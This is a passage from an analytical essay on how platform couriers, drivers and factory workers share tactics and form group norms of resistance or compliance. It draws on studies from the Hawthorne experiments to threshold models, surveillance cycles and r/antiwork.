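These managers cannot watch couriers work, so they look for oddities in the data, such as a courier completing an implausible number of orders in a short time, a payment that nobody can explain, or similar complaints about a courier from different customers. The managers said they often discovered tactics by luck, and one said that a problem could take a week or two to show up. They discovered some tactics only after couriers across a whole market had adopted them and the platform's overall figures had changed. Wide use exposed those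 tactics, so workers have reason to think that posting a tactic publicly is riskier than telling a friend privately.

When managers saw a suspicious pattern, they often began by checking whether their own system was badly set up, since couriers sometimes found a fault by chance and used it. If that did not explain the pattern, they might ask a restaurant whether the courier had collected the order. They classified what they found as gaming, fraud or industrial action, but the boundaries were unclear. One manager's company avoided outright accusations and wrote "potentially fraudulent". Another manager warned that calling something fraud could cause needless confrontation in some cultures, even when the company was right.

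How a platform classifies couriers' conduct affects how it treats them. One manager described responding to what the platform regarded as fraud with a notice and a warning, then a temporary block, and finally a permanent one. Another company blocked couriers for a couple of hours after a suspicious transaction and tied the rule to their bonuses, and its manager reported much less gaming and fraud afterwards. By contrast, couriers who went on strike sometimes got a meeting. Employees of conventional firms who face dismissal can often use a grievance procedure or go to arbitration. Couriers, whom most countries treat as self-employed, may have no comparable chance to give their side.

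A platform may also notice a tactic and do nothing. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 the company knew about a lot of fraud, but "nobody cared about it because we were growing business". Even later, country managers wanted growth, while fraud teams wanted checks that might slow it down. Cini, who studied Deliveroo couriers, argues that some rule-breaking serves the platform's economic interests because it makes the service more useful to everyone who depends on it. A company has little reason to stop such misconduct, at least while it wants to expand.

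Both sides describe the contest in similar terms. A manager in the study by Dasgupta and colleagues called it "cat and mouse", as Adam did in the interview about Uber drivers. *Everyday Algorithmic Resistance* (2025), a chapter on migrant food-delivery drivers, calls it a "tug-of-war". These drivers ignore the app's route planning, pace their workload and in some cases use bots to manipulate the system. Some of their tactics involve small groups, but much of what they do needs no organisation.

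### Who else reads the group

The Uber driver who moved to private groups believed that the companies had people in the public ones. He gave no example, and the study does not confirm it. But a company can read a public forum without planting anyone there. Adam's team downloaded one forum's 980,000 posts with ordinary software, and an employer could do the same. Uber also knows at least one of the places where drivers get advice, because its executives, including the chief executive, have given interviews to The Rideshare Guy, a YouTube channel with about 204,000 subscribers that advises drivers on how to earn more.

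Platforms have even easier access to messages on their own systems. FindWork could hand over the messages from 200 projects because it had kept them, although freelancers on the site behaved as if nobody was reading. Most online platform workers in Eurofound's survey reported that their communication was monitored, but the question covered all communication, so the answers do not show how many companies look for talk about tactics or complaints.

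Suspicion of surveillance affects a group even if nobody is watching. Members move useful advice into private chats, where experienced workers with many contacts can find it but newcomers often cannot. They may also become wary of strangers who ask how a tactic works, since a new driver and a company investigator would ask the same question.

An employer can have a harmless reason to read what workers post, since a forum may be the fastest place to learn that an app has crashed or that a new rule produces absurd results. But workers who post cannot know whether the employer will fix the problem or penalize them.

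### Fraud, safety and service

Employers have good reasons for some of their controls. Managers told Dasgupta and colleagues about restaurants and couriers who placed fake orders together and shared the compensation the platform owed for cancelled meals. Where customers paid in cash, some of the money never reached the company.

When a courier marks an order as delivered and keeps the food, the customer goes without a meal and the platform has to refund the whole order. One platform introduced a two-digit code to confirm each handover. According to one of its managers, wider use of the code cut such cases to a tenth of their earlier rate. The code may also help honest couriers whom customers falsely accuse, but it takes up every courier's time. If it adds 30 seconds to each of 20 deliveries, a courier who is paid per delivery loses ten minutes a shift because of other people's fraud.

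Some platforms periodically use facial recognition to confirm that the account holder is the person working. Couriers may find this intrusive, and some have understandable reasons for sharing an account. But a background check protects customers only if the person who passed it makes the delivery.

Safety complaints are harder to judge. A RideHail driver called Albert woke up one morning to find himself blocked from working. A passenger had reported him for falling asleep at the wheel and received a refund. Albert denied it, and other drivers described passengers who invented complaints to get their money back. The company could not ignore a report that might have been true, but it blocked Albert before he knew what the complaint was. Suspending a driver during an investigation is easier to defend than leaving the driver to find out the reason.

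Managers also defended control as a way of being fair to other couriers. A courier who fakes their location may get orders that would have gone to someone who was actually nearby. One manager said the company took gaming seriously because "somebody else is losing out". This argument suits managers, but workers who follow the rules may well agree with it. Peer groups can therefore divide more easily over tactics that take work from other members than over tactics that harm only the company.

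### Whether resistance strengthens control

Dasgupta and colleagues argue that workers who exploit weaknesses in a system help the company find and repair them. They call this unwitting free labour, because couriers in effect test and debug the software that manages them. After couriers declined orders together to push up fees, one platform capped fees at £45 in at least some places. After some couriers falsified their locations, platforms monitored location more closely. Both measures also applied to couriers who had done nothing wrong, and over time such measures could leave workers with fewer ways to influence the system.

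The managers' accounts show that particular tactics prompted particular controls, but they are weaker evidence that couriers would have had more freedom if they had never resisted. The study has no comparison with a platform where couriers did not resist, and a growing company might have added identity checks and fee limits anyway. Managers knowingly tolerated fraud in 2015 and 2016, so although couriers had exposed the weaknesses by then, the company chose when to deal with them.

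The managers may also have had reasons to blame workers for unpopular controls. Only nine of the 73 people who accepted the researchers' LinkedIn invitation agreed to an interview, and the other interviewees came through personal contacts and referrals. The managers would not share internal documents, so the researchers could not check what they said. New controls also do not always burden every worker heavily. Most couriers probably rarely see an offer above £45, whereas a handover code affects every delivery that uses it.

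A company can often defeat a covert tactic by closing a loophole with a software update, but it cannot end a complaint or a lawsuit that way. Adam says in the University of Göttingen interview that confronting can have more lasting effects than self-optimizing, especially when it contributes to changes in institutions or regulation. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that strikes may be more likely than individual tactics to lead to negotiations and concessions. A covert tactic may still be the sensible choice for an individual worker, because it can bring in money this week, while a campaign may take years and benefit people who took no part.

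Hiding can increase surveillance even when workers are not exploiting a weakness. Anteby and Chan (2018), in *A Self-Fulfilling Cycle of Coercive Surveillance*, studied airport security screeners at the US Transportation Security Administration. The screeners felt constantly watched, yet felt that managers barely noticed them as individuals. According to Boston University's account of interviews with 89 employees and their managers, screeners said they were recognized only for their mistakes. They responded with what the researchers call invisibility practices, such as staying out of view of the cameras, going for walks and lingering in the restrooms. Managers took this as a reason to watch them more closely, which gave the screeners more reason to hide.

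Curtis Chan said that mistrust in such a cycle "spirals out of control" (Boston College, *Curtis Chan*). Whether a cycle keeps growing depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose managers would review ten hours of camera footage a week if nobody hid, each hour of reviewing leads screeners to spend half an hour out of sight, and each hour out of sight leads managers to review one more hour. The first ten hours of reviewing lead to five hours of hiding, which lead to five more hours of reviewing, then two and a half more hours of hiding, and so on. The totals settle at 20 hours of reviewing and ten of hiding. If each hour of reviewing instead led to a full hour of hiding, both totals would keep growing until managers ran out of time or screeners ran out of places to hide.

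Employers can react more strongly when workers share a tactic. One screener who disappears for ten minutes may just need a break. If colleagues recommend the same quiet corridor to each other, managers see a pattern and may suspect a plan, even though each person only went there for a break. The additional surveillance also covers screeners who never hide, and they may then start to avoid the cameras themselves.

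The airport study concerns cameras and human supervisors, so it cannot show how often the cycle occurs under algorithmic management. Software could make the cycle worse by flagging every unexplained gap, or interrupt it by recording a harmless explanation. The screeners' main complaint suggests that employers could respond with recognition rather than more footage. Chan noted that screeners got no recognition for the good things they did, such as helping a passenger at a stressful moment. If supervisors noticed such help as readily as a long break, screeners would have less reason to stay out of sight.

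## How resistance becomes a group norm, and how compliance can too

A tactic can spread widely without becoming a norm. Suppose a courier reads in a group chat that 12 colleagues declined a £3 order that evening. The courier then knows what others do. If members reply that nobody should work for £3, the courier also knows what they approve of, at least in public. If they then ridicule someone who took the order, the courier learns that the group penalises people who accept such orders.

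Colleagues' behaviour, their approval and the fear of ridicule can each change a worker's behaviour without the others. A courier may copy colleagues because a platform may find it harder to penalise 12 people than one. People can approve of declining bad orders and still take them when they need the money. Someone who fears ridicule may follow a norm they privately think is foolish. A count of declined orders does not distinguish between these cases.

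### Limits on output in two factories

The best-known case of output restriction comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne Works near Chicago. In 1931 and 1932, researchers watched 14 men wire, solder and inspect telephone switching equipment there, in what they called the Bank Wiring Room. Roethlisberger and Dickson reported in *Management and the Worker* (1939) that the men thought two finished units were a proper day's work. Two units took 6,000 or 6,600 connections, depending on the model, which was 82% or 90% of the company's target of 7,312.

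The men could see each other's pace, and their norm set both a maximum and a minimum. They called a man who worked too fast a "rate buster" and sometimes punched him on the upper arm. They called a man who did too little a "chiseler", because the company paid them partly on the group's output and a slow worker cost the others money.

Hawthorne workers may have given up bonuses because they valued belonging to the group more than the money, according to *Critical Thinking Exercise 2*, a teaching exercise from Oxford University Press. But this was during the Depression, and the men also feared that higher output would lead the company to cut the pay rate or lay people off. Loyalty and long-term self-interest both gave them reason to limit output, so the case can't show which mattered more.

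The sociologist Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in the mid-1940s in a machine shop that paid by the piece. He found that the group held back output "day in and day out", in several ways. On well-paid jobs, operators kept their earnings to about $1.25 an hour because they expected the company to cut the piece rate if they earned more. On badly paid jobs, they slowed down and took the guaranteed hourly wage, which was 85 cents for Roy.

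Among pieceworkers, only holding back on easy jobs needs a group norm. Suppose an operator earns five cents a piece, with a guaranteed minimum of 85 cents an hour. On a hard job he can finish at most 15 pieces an hour, worth 75 cents. He gets 85 cents whether he finishes 15 or five, so he has no reason to hurry, whatever his colleagues think. On an easy job he might finish 30 pieces, worth $1.50. If he stops at 25, he gives up 25 cents an hour to protect a piece rate that everyone shares, and he may do so only because the others expect it. Working below capacity is therefore weak evidence of a group norm unless one knows what the extra effort would have earned.

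Hawthorne also produced a norm of working harder. In an earlier experiment, five women assembled relays (electrical switches) in a separate room, and the company based their pay on the group's output instead of the output of a department of about 100. *Is there a Hawthorne effect?* (Geoffroy, 2019), a critical review of the experiments, describes how managers reprimanded four of the women for talking and removed two. One of the replacements was the fastest assembler in the department and supported her family. She urged the others every day to make more relays, and they needed her agreement before taking time off. When one woman slowed down, another, usually her neighbour, sped up to keep the group's output steady.

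The pay rule gave the women a reason to push each other. If one of them produced an extra $5 worth of relays, her own share was about $1 in a group of five but only five cents in a group of 100. In a second experiment, five other women stayed in the ordinary department but were paid as a small group. Their output rose by 12.6%, then fell by 16.4% when the old pay system returned.

Researchers dispute how much output rose in the first room. Weekly production went from 2,400 relays to about 3,000, but Geoffroy notes that the women assembled only five types of relay, compared with 150 in the main department. He also notes that some statistical reanalyses find no increase. Managers had chosen the two replacements, so the norm did not come entirely from the group. Still, workers in the same factory pressed each other to work slower in one room and faster in another.

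### When pay depends on the group's average

When software ranks workers against each other, they have a reason to slow down together even if they expect no rate cut. In a simple model of a large group, each worker's pay depends on how their effort compares with the average:

pay = 100 × own effort ÷ average effort.

Effort is tiring, and each extra unit is harder than the last, so its cost to the worker is effort² ÷ 2.

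One worker in a large group barely affects the average, so each works until another unit of effort would cost as much as it earns. That unit costs an amount equal to the worker's current effort and earns 100 ÷ average effort. If everyone does this, each worker's effort equals the average, so effort² = 100 and everyone works at 10. Each worker is paid 100, bears an effort cost of 50 and nets 50.

If everyone works at 5 instead, each is still average and still gets 100. The cost of effort falls to 12.5, so each nets 87.5. But the low average makes defecting very profitable. A defector does best by working at 20, which brings in 400, costs 200 and leaves 200. That is 112.5 more than the defector would net by following the norm, so the norm will hold only if the sanction for defecting feels worse than losing that amount.

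| Effort the group agrees on | Each member nets | Defector's best effort | Defector nets | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 9 | 59.5 | 11.1 | 61.7 | More than 2.2 |
| 8 | 68 | 12.5 | 78.1 | More than 10.1 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 20 | 200 | More than 112.5 |

Mild restriction is much easier to maintain. Workers who hold to 8 get almost half the benefit of holding to 5, with a sanction less than a tenth as severe.

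The model also shows why large groups have trouble punishing anyone. In a group of 100 that holds effort to 5, each colleague loses about 2.9 when one defector works at 20. Few people will start a quarrel over so little, so the sanction has to take little effort, like a sarcastic remark. In a group of four, the defector's effort raises the average noticeably, which reduces the defector's gain to at most about 22.5, while each colleague loses about 19. Members of a small group therefore have less temptation to defect and more reason to object when someone does.

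Workers who stay together may also keep to the norm because breaking it could end it. Suppose pay is weekly and one defection would make the whole group give up on the norm and go back to working at 10. The defector would gain 112.5 in the first week and lose 37.5 in every later one, ending up worse off after more than three of those later weeks. This deters defection only if the others would notice it and the defector expects to stay, so it doesn't work for anonymous platform workers who might leave next month.

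As more workers slow down, the temptation to keep working hard grows. The first worker to drop from 10 to 5 gives up 12.5, but the last one gives up 112.5 when everyone else already works at 5. Disapproval of hard workers therefore has to grow too, or the norm will stop spreading.

### Fruit pickers who could see each other

In *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul (2005) describe a British fruit farm that used a pay scheme much like this one. The pay for each kilogram depended on the average productivity of everyone picking in the field that day, so a worker who picked faster lowered the rate for the rest. Partway through the season, the farm switched to a piece rate that did not depend on colleagues' output. The average worker was at least 50% more productive under the piece rate.

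Pickers had held back more when they worked beside friends, and only when they could see each other. One kind of fruit grew on plants tall enough to block the view, and the old scheme did not reduce output there. The economists therefore ruled out pure altruism, since someone who slowed down purely out of kindness would have done so behind the tall plants too. The pickers may have feared a sanction, or may have been willing to go slowly only if others visibly did the same, but productivity data can't distinguish between these explanations.

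The whole farm changed schemes at once, so something else that changed during the season could explain part of the increase. The difference between the two kinds of fruit makes this less likely to be the main reason, because better weather or more practice should have affected both.

Friends can move towards a common pace even when they have nothing to gain from it as a group. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2010) studied pickers whose effort didn't affect each other's pay, combining the firm's productivity records with data on who was friends with whom. Pickers were significantly more productive alongside friends more able than themselves than with no friends nearby. Alongside less able friends, they slowed down and lost earnings.

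Like the pickers behind the tall plants, drivers and couriers seldom see each other work. Screenshots can partly make up for this, although workers can choose which ones to post. A leaderboard that names workers might help more. Employers introduce leaderboards to make workers compete, but they also show the group who is working faster than agreed.

### How many others have to join first

Someone has to resist first, and other workers may wait to see whether anyone joins in. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a riot, but he also applies the idea to strikes. Striking is riskier when few others do it, so he expects untenured teachers, who are easier to dismiss, to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

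Suppose each of 100 workers will ignore a new rule once a certain number of others have. One worker has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first worker ignores the rule, which is enough for the second to join. Those two are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 ignore it. If the second worker's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first worker would ignore the rule, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others to do so.

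The two groups are almost identical, yet an observer would probably call the first militant and the second obedient. Granovetter warns against drawing conclusions about individuals from what a group does. In a workplace where only one person resists, a mass refusal may start if just one more person changes their mind.

The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F gives the share whose thresholds are no higher than that. If 60% have joined, for example, the share at the next step is everyone with a threshold of 60% or less. The process stops when the two shares are equal.

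Small changes also matter when thresholds are more realistic. Granovetter modelled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with a mean of 25, and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the number who joined rose gradually to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumped to nearly 100. The average threshold hadn't changed, but more people had very low thresholds, so enough joined early for others to follow.

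Real people don't follow such exact rules. In a simulation, Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes act before their threshold was reached, or fail to act after it, with the probability of acting given by

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m(T − L))).

Here T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage who have already joined, and a lower m means more randomness. At m = 0.2, one of the tested levels, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of acting when only 1% have joined. The lack of anyone with a threshold of 1 is then much less likely to stop everyone else from joining.

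A little randomness of this kind made the outcome easier to predict, because the outcome depended less on one or two people. The randomness could also start a cascade in a group, especially a large one, where nobody had been willing to go first. The simulation did not use data on real workers, but it suggests that the sudden collapse in the original example is an extreme case.

People can reach their threshold for joining in without approving of what the group does. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing was right or even particularly want to do it. None could admit this without losing status, so each joined in once others had. Similarly, workers who ridicule those who follow the rules might each prefer to follow them. Drivers' groups do shame members who accept low pay, but the shaming alone does not show how many members believe in the norm.

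The threshold theory also fits some kinds of resistance better than others. It makes sense if an employer dismisses whoever falls furthest behind the average, because slowing down then becomes safer as others join. Under the relative pay scheme in the earlier model, slowing down costs a worker more pay as others join, so a cascade would need strong social pressure to keep going.

### What a visible forum changes

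Resistance can't spread by example if nobody sees it, as with the r/antiwork reader who quietly did less. Granovetter describes how people may hold back when those who have acted keep it secret, because they don't realise that enough others have joined to meet their own thresholds. This problem is called pluralistic ignorance.

A forum can end that ignorance, or it can make workers overestimate how many others have acted. In the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, if people notice only half of those who have acted, the worker with a threshold of 1 does not notice the first person, and a chain that would otherwise have reached everyone stops immediately. In the group where nobody has a threshold of 1, if a busy forum makes each person who acts look like two, both workers with a threshold of 2 join the first. Those three look like six, and the rest soon follow, so exaggerated reports of resistance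 can lead to actual mass resistance.

Group size also affects whether resistance starts. If one worker in 100 is willing to act alone, a random chat group of ten has about a 10% chance of including such a person, while a forum of 1,000 almost certainly has one. Chance still matters a great deal in groups of 100. Granovetter calculates that when groups of that size form at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds for joining in, no one acts in 37% of them and exactly one person does in another 14%. Couriers in two cities could therefore hold the same views but end up with very different habits.

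Small groups may compensate by having more influence over their members. In another of his examples, someone with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined, just short of the threshold. But 15 of this person's 20 friends in the crowd have joined. If each friend counts twice as much as a stranger, the share who have joined is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins too. Similarly, a courier might ignore a national forum but follow three friends in a private chat.

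Visibility can also hold resistance back. Workers may learn from an accurate count that few people use a tactic everybody talks about. Managers can read a public forum, which makes joining in riskier and raises workers' thresholds for taking part. Some people may also pull out when resistance becomes too popular. Granovetter imagines cautious people who join a riot when half the crowd has, then leave once participation passes 90%, because they expect a riot that large to bring reprisals. Workers who use a shared loophole have a similar reason to stop once its use becomes widespread.

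What a forum mostly shows, moreover, is talk. Readers see members praise a refusal but not whether those members refused anything themselves.

### Groups that teach compliance

Close ties between workers make any norm stronger, including a norm of working hard for the employer. Seashore (1954), in *Group Cohesiveness in the Industrial Work Group*, surveyed 5,871 people in 228 work groups at a machinery factory and compared their answers with their output. Seashore called a group cohesive if its members wanted to stay in it. Output varied less between members of cohesive groups, which suggests that these groups enforced a standard. Cohesive groups also differed more from the factory norm than other groups did, with some producing more and some less.

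Cohesive groups tended to produce more than the norm when their members felt supported by the company, and less when they did not. Mistrust therefore seems to matter most where workers are close to each other. In less cohesive groups, output was, if anything, higher where people felt less supported, although this difference was not statistically significant. Seashore suggests that workers without a group to rely on produced more out of anxiety.

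The survey measured everything at one time, so high output could have led managers to treat a group better and so made it feel supported. The results held for actual output but not when Seashore used workers' opinions of a reasonable output instead, so those opinions may be a poor guide to how much a group produces.

In a laboratory experiment, Schachter and colleagues varied how cohesive groups were. When group members urged each other to slow down, cohesive groups changed their pace more than others. When members urged each other to speed up, cohesiveness made no apparent difference. Schachter attributed this to participants already having good reason to work fast and little holding them back. In the factory, where going faster was harder, cohesiveness made a difference in both directions.

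Members of cohesive groups were also less likely to feel nervous at work or under pressure to produce more. So if a group of monitored workers is calm, its members may have come to terms with the employer, or they may feel protected by a shared limit on output.

Online groups can also teach caution. *Pacifying the Algorithm*, by Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch, analysed comments by freelancers on the platform Upwork. The freelancers shared ways to avoid trouble with software whose workings they could not see, such as staying inconspicuous and keeping their emotions in check. The paper calls this anticipatory compliance, because workers obey before the platform has asked them for anything.

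Such caution can be reasonable even when the feared rule may not exist. Suppose a freelancer could earn an extra $200 by contacting more clients but believes there is a 5% chance that the platform would close the account, at a cost of $10,000 in lost work. The expected loss is $500, so the freelancer holds back. If everyone reasons this way, nobody finds out whether the rule is real. Members who held back keep their accounts, which seems to confirm that the advice works.

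A false rumour about a harmless tactic is easier to correct than a false warning because someone will eventually try the tactic. Mistaken warnings may therefore last longer on forums than mistaken tips. Members may also object to warnings less often, since they could be blamed if others ignore a warning and lose their accounts, while workers who follow a mistaken one are unlikely to complain about earnings they never knew they missed.

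Public agreement with a platform's rules can also hide private resistance. A freelancer who takes payment outside the platform has good reason to tell strangers never to do it. Newcomers then see a norm of compliance that experienced members don't follow, much as a newcomer to r/antiwork may see a norm of resistance that most workers don't share. A monitored employee may be advised to comply by the group closest to her, as the marketing coordinator was when her team on WhatsApp told her to accept a tracker.

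### How little is known about cause

Workers who share a forum may behave alike because they already agreed when they joined, or because they are reacting to the same event. Granovetter repeats Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without copying anyone. If a platform cuts its fees on Monday and couriers decline more orders on Tuesday, they may be reacting to the cut rather than to anything said in the group chat.

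One early test of thresholds used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. David Dozier used 18 of the villages to estimate how women's characteristics related to their thresholds, then predicted the outcome in the other five. The threshold model did much better than ordinary methods when the estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Some of the characteristics could only have been measured afterwards, so even the good predictions may overstate how well the model works. Researchers who wanted to apply the model to couriers would need to know who declined orders, when they did so, and whose refusals each of them had seen.

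Experiments on online workers come closer to showing cause, but they have not tested how workers respond to their peers' expectations or opinions. Benson and colleagues changed which jobs workers took by planting false reviews of employers on Turkopticon. The German van-rental experiment varied whether a person or an algorithm managed the workers.

An experiment with music provides some evidence that visible behaviour can spread online. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let thousands of people download unfamiliar songs, and showed some of them how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one. When people could see these counts, popular songs became more popular and it was harder to predict which songs would succeed. However, following the crowd is riskier for couriers, who may lose their accounts, than it was for these listeners.

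A direct test would need groups of couriers who have no contact with the other groups. Researchers could truthfully tell some groups how many colleagues decline the lowest-paid orders, tell others how many approve of declining them, and tell the rest neither. Comparing the orders each group then declined would separate the effect of learning that others resist from the effect of learning that they approve. Sanctions would be harder to test because researchers can't ethically arrange for workers to be ridiculed. Few platforms would welcome any experiment that might teach couriers to refuse work.

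## How contact with other workers changes views of one's own labour

A courier who declines a £3 order because the group expects members to may still think the order was fair. Contact with other workers could also change how couriers see the job itself, including who is to blame for a bad week, which hours count as work, whether they are running a business or working for a boss, and how much effort they owe the company.

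These beliefs affect each other. Suppose a ride-hailing driver is logged in for eight hours, carries passengers for four of them and earns $120. That is $30 an hour if only time with passengers counts as work, and $15 if waiting counts too. A driver who thinks like a business owner may see waiting as a normal risk and blame low earnings on choosing the wrong place or time. One who thinks like an employee is more likely to see waiting as unpaid work and blame the company for sending too few trips.

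### Why workers play along

The sociologist Michael Burawoy studied why factory workers willingly put effort into jobs they had little say in. Machine operators played a game they called "making out", adjusting their pace to production quotas and piece rates. Jobs varied in difficulty, and operators settled for the basic pay on the hardest ones, as in Roy's machine shop. The uncertainty kept them interested, and winning brought status. Burawoy gave an experienced operator a ham in thanks for teaching him to play better.

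Consent in this sense means that workers try hard to win a contest whose terms the company set, even if they don't approve of their pay or their managers. Purcell and Brook (2022), in *At Least I'm My Own Boss!*, explain that such games relieve the frustration of having little control while keeping production going. Operators trying to beat the rate also have less reason to ask who set it.

Ride-hailing drivers play games too, although most of them work alone. For *“Making Out” While Driving* (2022), Lindsey Cameron interviewed 63 drivers, many of them more than once, in 23 North American cities. In the relational game, one of two she describes, drivers try to please passengers and use passenger ratings to keep score. One driver gave two hungry passengers water and summer sausage. Drivers who played this game did not report earning more in tips. They tended to follow the app's suggestions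 and to feel that it worked in their favour.

In the efficiency game, drivers tried to earn as much as possible for their time driving and did nothing extra for passengers. The app didn't let them measure this rate accurately, so they made their own tracking tools, and some manipulated the app. They saw the company as an opponent but still put effort into winning the game, which shows that a driver can both mistrust the company and consent to the work.

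Cameron's later article, *The Making of the “Good Bad” Job* (2024), argues that algorithmic management produces consent through choices that are constant but confined. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, she gave the examples of drivers deciding whether to accept a ride, which navigation app to follow, whether to talk to the passenger and whether to leave a rating. She called this choice "small but real". A driver who does not set the fare may still make five such decisions on each of 20 trips, or 100 in a shift.

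Some drivers try to outwit the app by turning it off and on or declining several rides in a row to push up the price. According to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, this too can give drivers a sense of choice, and it helps the company because they stay online. Some of the tactics workers teach each other may therefore make the job more bearable without weakening the company's control.

But drivers may also stay online because they need the money. All but one of the 63 drivers in Cameron's earlier study drove to pay for household essentials. Burawoy himself later argued that consent had come to depend more on the fear of losing one's job. The theory is also hard to test if both obeying the app and gaming it count as consent. Researchers could test it better by giving some drivers more small choices at the same pay and checking whether they stayed online longer than the others. If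 they did, the sense of choice would have an effect that financial need could not explain.

### What workers compare

Contact with colleagues taught workers to play the game better. In the factory, comparison was part of the game, and operators asked each other whether they were making out and shunned rate busters. Cameron cites similar research on service work, in which casino staff discussed how the highest earners got their tips, and an experienced hotel concierge advised a new one to make guests think a booking had been difficult.

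When Cameron asked one ride-hailing driver whether he ever saw other drivers, the driver said he saw their car icons when he checked the passenger app. A forum can give drivers like him the advice and competition they lack, which may make them more eager to treat their work as a game.

Boasts about earnings can also make workers blame themselves. Suppose 100 equally skilled drivers earn an average of $800 a week, with a standard deviation of $100 due entirely to luck. The five luckiest will average about $1,000. If only those five post their earnings, a driver who made $800 will seem to be $200 behind and may conclude that they lack skill. Records from all 100 drivers would show that $800 was normal.

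Comparison is more likely to weaken consent when workers discuss the rules they work under, such as how the company sets pay. A driver whose income has fallen may blame their own choices until 40 others report the same fall, which gives the driver reason to doubt that better choices would have helped. Workers who find that their losses differ may instead blame their own choices, even if the company is treating some of them worse.

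Close ties between colleagues do not necessarily make them more critical of their workplace. Just Tech's *Orchestrated Alliance* (2025) draws on research for a book on trust at work. In that research, office and service workers relied on personal ties to cope with insecurity. These ties felt supportive but often bound the workers more tightly to unequal workplaces. Ride-hailing drivers in New York instead connected through a sense of being in the same position, which the article calls class consciousness. This might make it easier for them to criticise the company together, but they also worked in a different industry, so the type of relationship may not explain the whole difference.

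### Being one's own boss

Purcell and Brook argue that governments, employers and welfare systems encourage people to see themselves as small businesses, responsible for their own success. Self-employment then looks like the greatest freedom a worker can have, even if a platform closely controls the work. This helps explain why someone might accept poor conditions and say that at least they are their own boss.

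The same person may also resent being controlled. Purcell and Brook draw on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who thought that people hold ideas absorbed from powerful groups alongside ideas from their own experience, even when the two conflict. A driver might call herself her own boss when she explains why she chose the job, and a worker when the app blocks her account. Talking to other drivers may change how often she uses each description without making her abandon either. A survey that asked her to choose between "entrepreneur" and "worker" would not show that she uses both.

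Purcell and Brook offer a theory but do not measure how many platform workers think this way. Their theory also risks treating the entrepreneurial view as a mistake that experience should correct. Some drivers can choose their hours, work for several apps and decline jobs, so they have reason to feel more independent than an employee with fixed shifts.

Workers' views can also change without any influence from their peers. *Professionals, purpose-seekers, and passers-through* followed 460 microworkers over time to see how they reconciled commitment to a platform with alienation, a feeling of being cut off from one's work. It found alienation, but also that commitment could change how workers saw their situation. Workers who have decided to stay have a reason to look for something worthwhile in the job.

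### When community makes the work more meaningful

*Algorithmic management of crowdworkers* (Van Zoonen, Sivunen and Treem, 2024) surveyed 1,291 crowdworkers. Workers who experienced more algorithmic control, meaning closer direction by the software, found their work less meaningful. Those who experienced more algorithmic matching, in which the software pairs workers with tasks, found it more meaningful. *Finding meaning in crowdwork*, a related survey of 412 crowdworkers, also found that the software's coordination of work and the feeling of being quantified by it had different effects.

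In the larger survey, control and matching were linked to workers' sense of identity and belonging, which was in turn linked to how meaningful they found the work. This mediation was partial, as some of the association with meaningfulness remained after the researchers accounted for identity and belonging.

The researchers also found that crowdworkers organised their own support and social confirmation in online communities, which gave them a sense of meaning. A worker who feels recognised by others may have less reason to leave or fight the platform, in which case the community would help the company keep workers it had done little to support. But a worker who cares more about the job may also be more willing to fight for better conditions.

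The survey measured meaningfulness, not resistance, so it can't show which of these happens. People who already find the work meaningful may also be more inclined to join a community. To find out whether belonging to one reduces resistance, researchers would need to ask the same workers what they later did about low pay or unfair decisions.

### What anti-work forums say about effort

Users of the forum r/antiwork take a much more critical view of work. In *Work Is not Working Anymore?*, Guazzo and Gandini (2024) analysed the 100 most upvoted posts between March 2021 and March 2022. They argue that people have learned to treat a career as a test of their passion and effort, so those who struggle may blame themselves. In the popular posts, users instead blamed low wages, high housing costs and abusive employers.

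Many posts also questioned how much effort workers owed. One tradesman wrote that his contract included a $3,000 bonus for making the company $150,000 in profit. He said he had doubled the profit and received a pair of socks. Another user mocked a motivational message about good work being rewarded with more opportunities, because in practice this meant more work. The related slogan "act your wage" means matching effort to pay, which is close to what P9 decided to do after reading the forum.

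Some users criticised their employers in the language of business. They wrote about "supply and demand" and argued that an employer who can't pay enough has no more right to complain than someone who can't afford an expensive car. One user posted a chat in which they asked for a higher price to stay in the job. These users still saw themselves as sellers in a market but had become less willing to accept low pay, so workers can become harder to manage while keeping an entrepreneurial outlook.

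The sample shows what members applauded, but not how many readers changed their minds or what happened to those who quit. It also provides little evidence about platform workers. When Medlar and colleagues sorted the forum's discussions into topics, a topic about driving and delivery work made up only 0.5% of the content in the first half of 2022.

Posts on r/antiwork may also suggest that the forum changes people's views more often than it does. For *The Emergent R/Antiwork Revolution and Managerial Allies*, Stillman (2023) observed the forum for two years and interviewed managers who used it. Some managers posted that the forum had changed their views on labour, and workers on the forum always responded with approval. But the managers Stillman interviewed had mostly held their grievances before they joined, and the forum reinforced them.

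Reinforcing existing views is still a form of influence. The managers learned about concerns that their own staff would not usually have shared with them, and became more sympathetic. Many identified with the people they managed. A manager who already disliked the system might therefore treat staff differently, even though their general opinion of capitalism had not changed.

### Selection or influence

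Even if a critical forum changes nobody's mind, its members can differ greatly from other workers because of who chose to join. Suppose 300 of 1,000 drivers blame the company for their low earnings, and 700 blame themselves. Half of the 300 and a tenth of the 700 join a forum. Of its 220 members, 150 (68%) blame the company, compared with 19% of the 780 drivers outside it.

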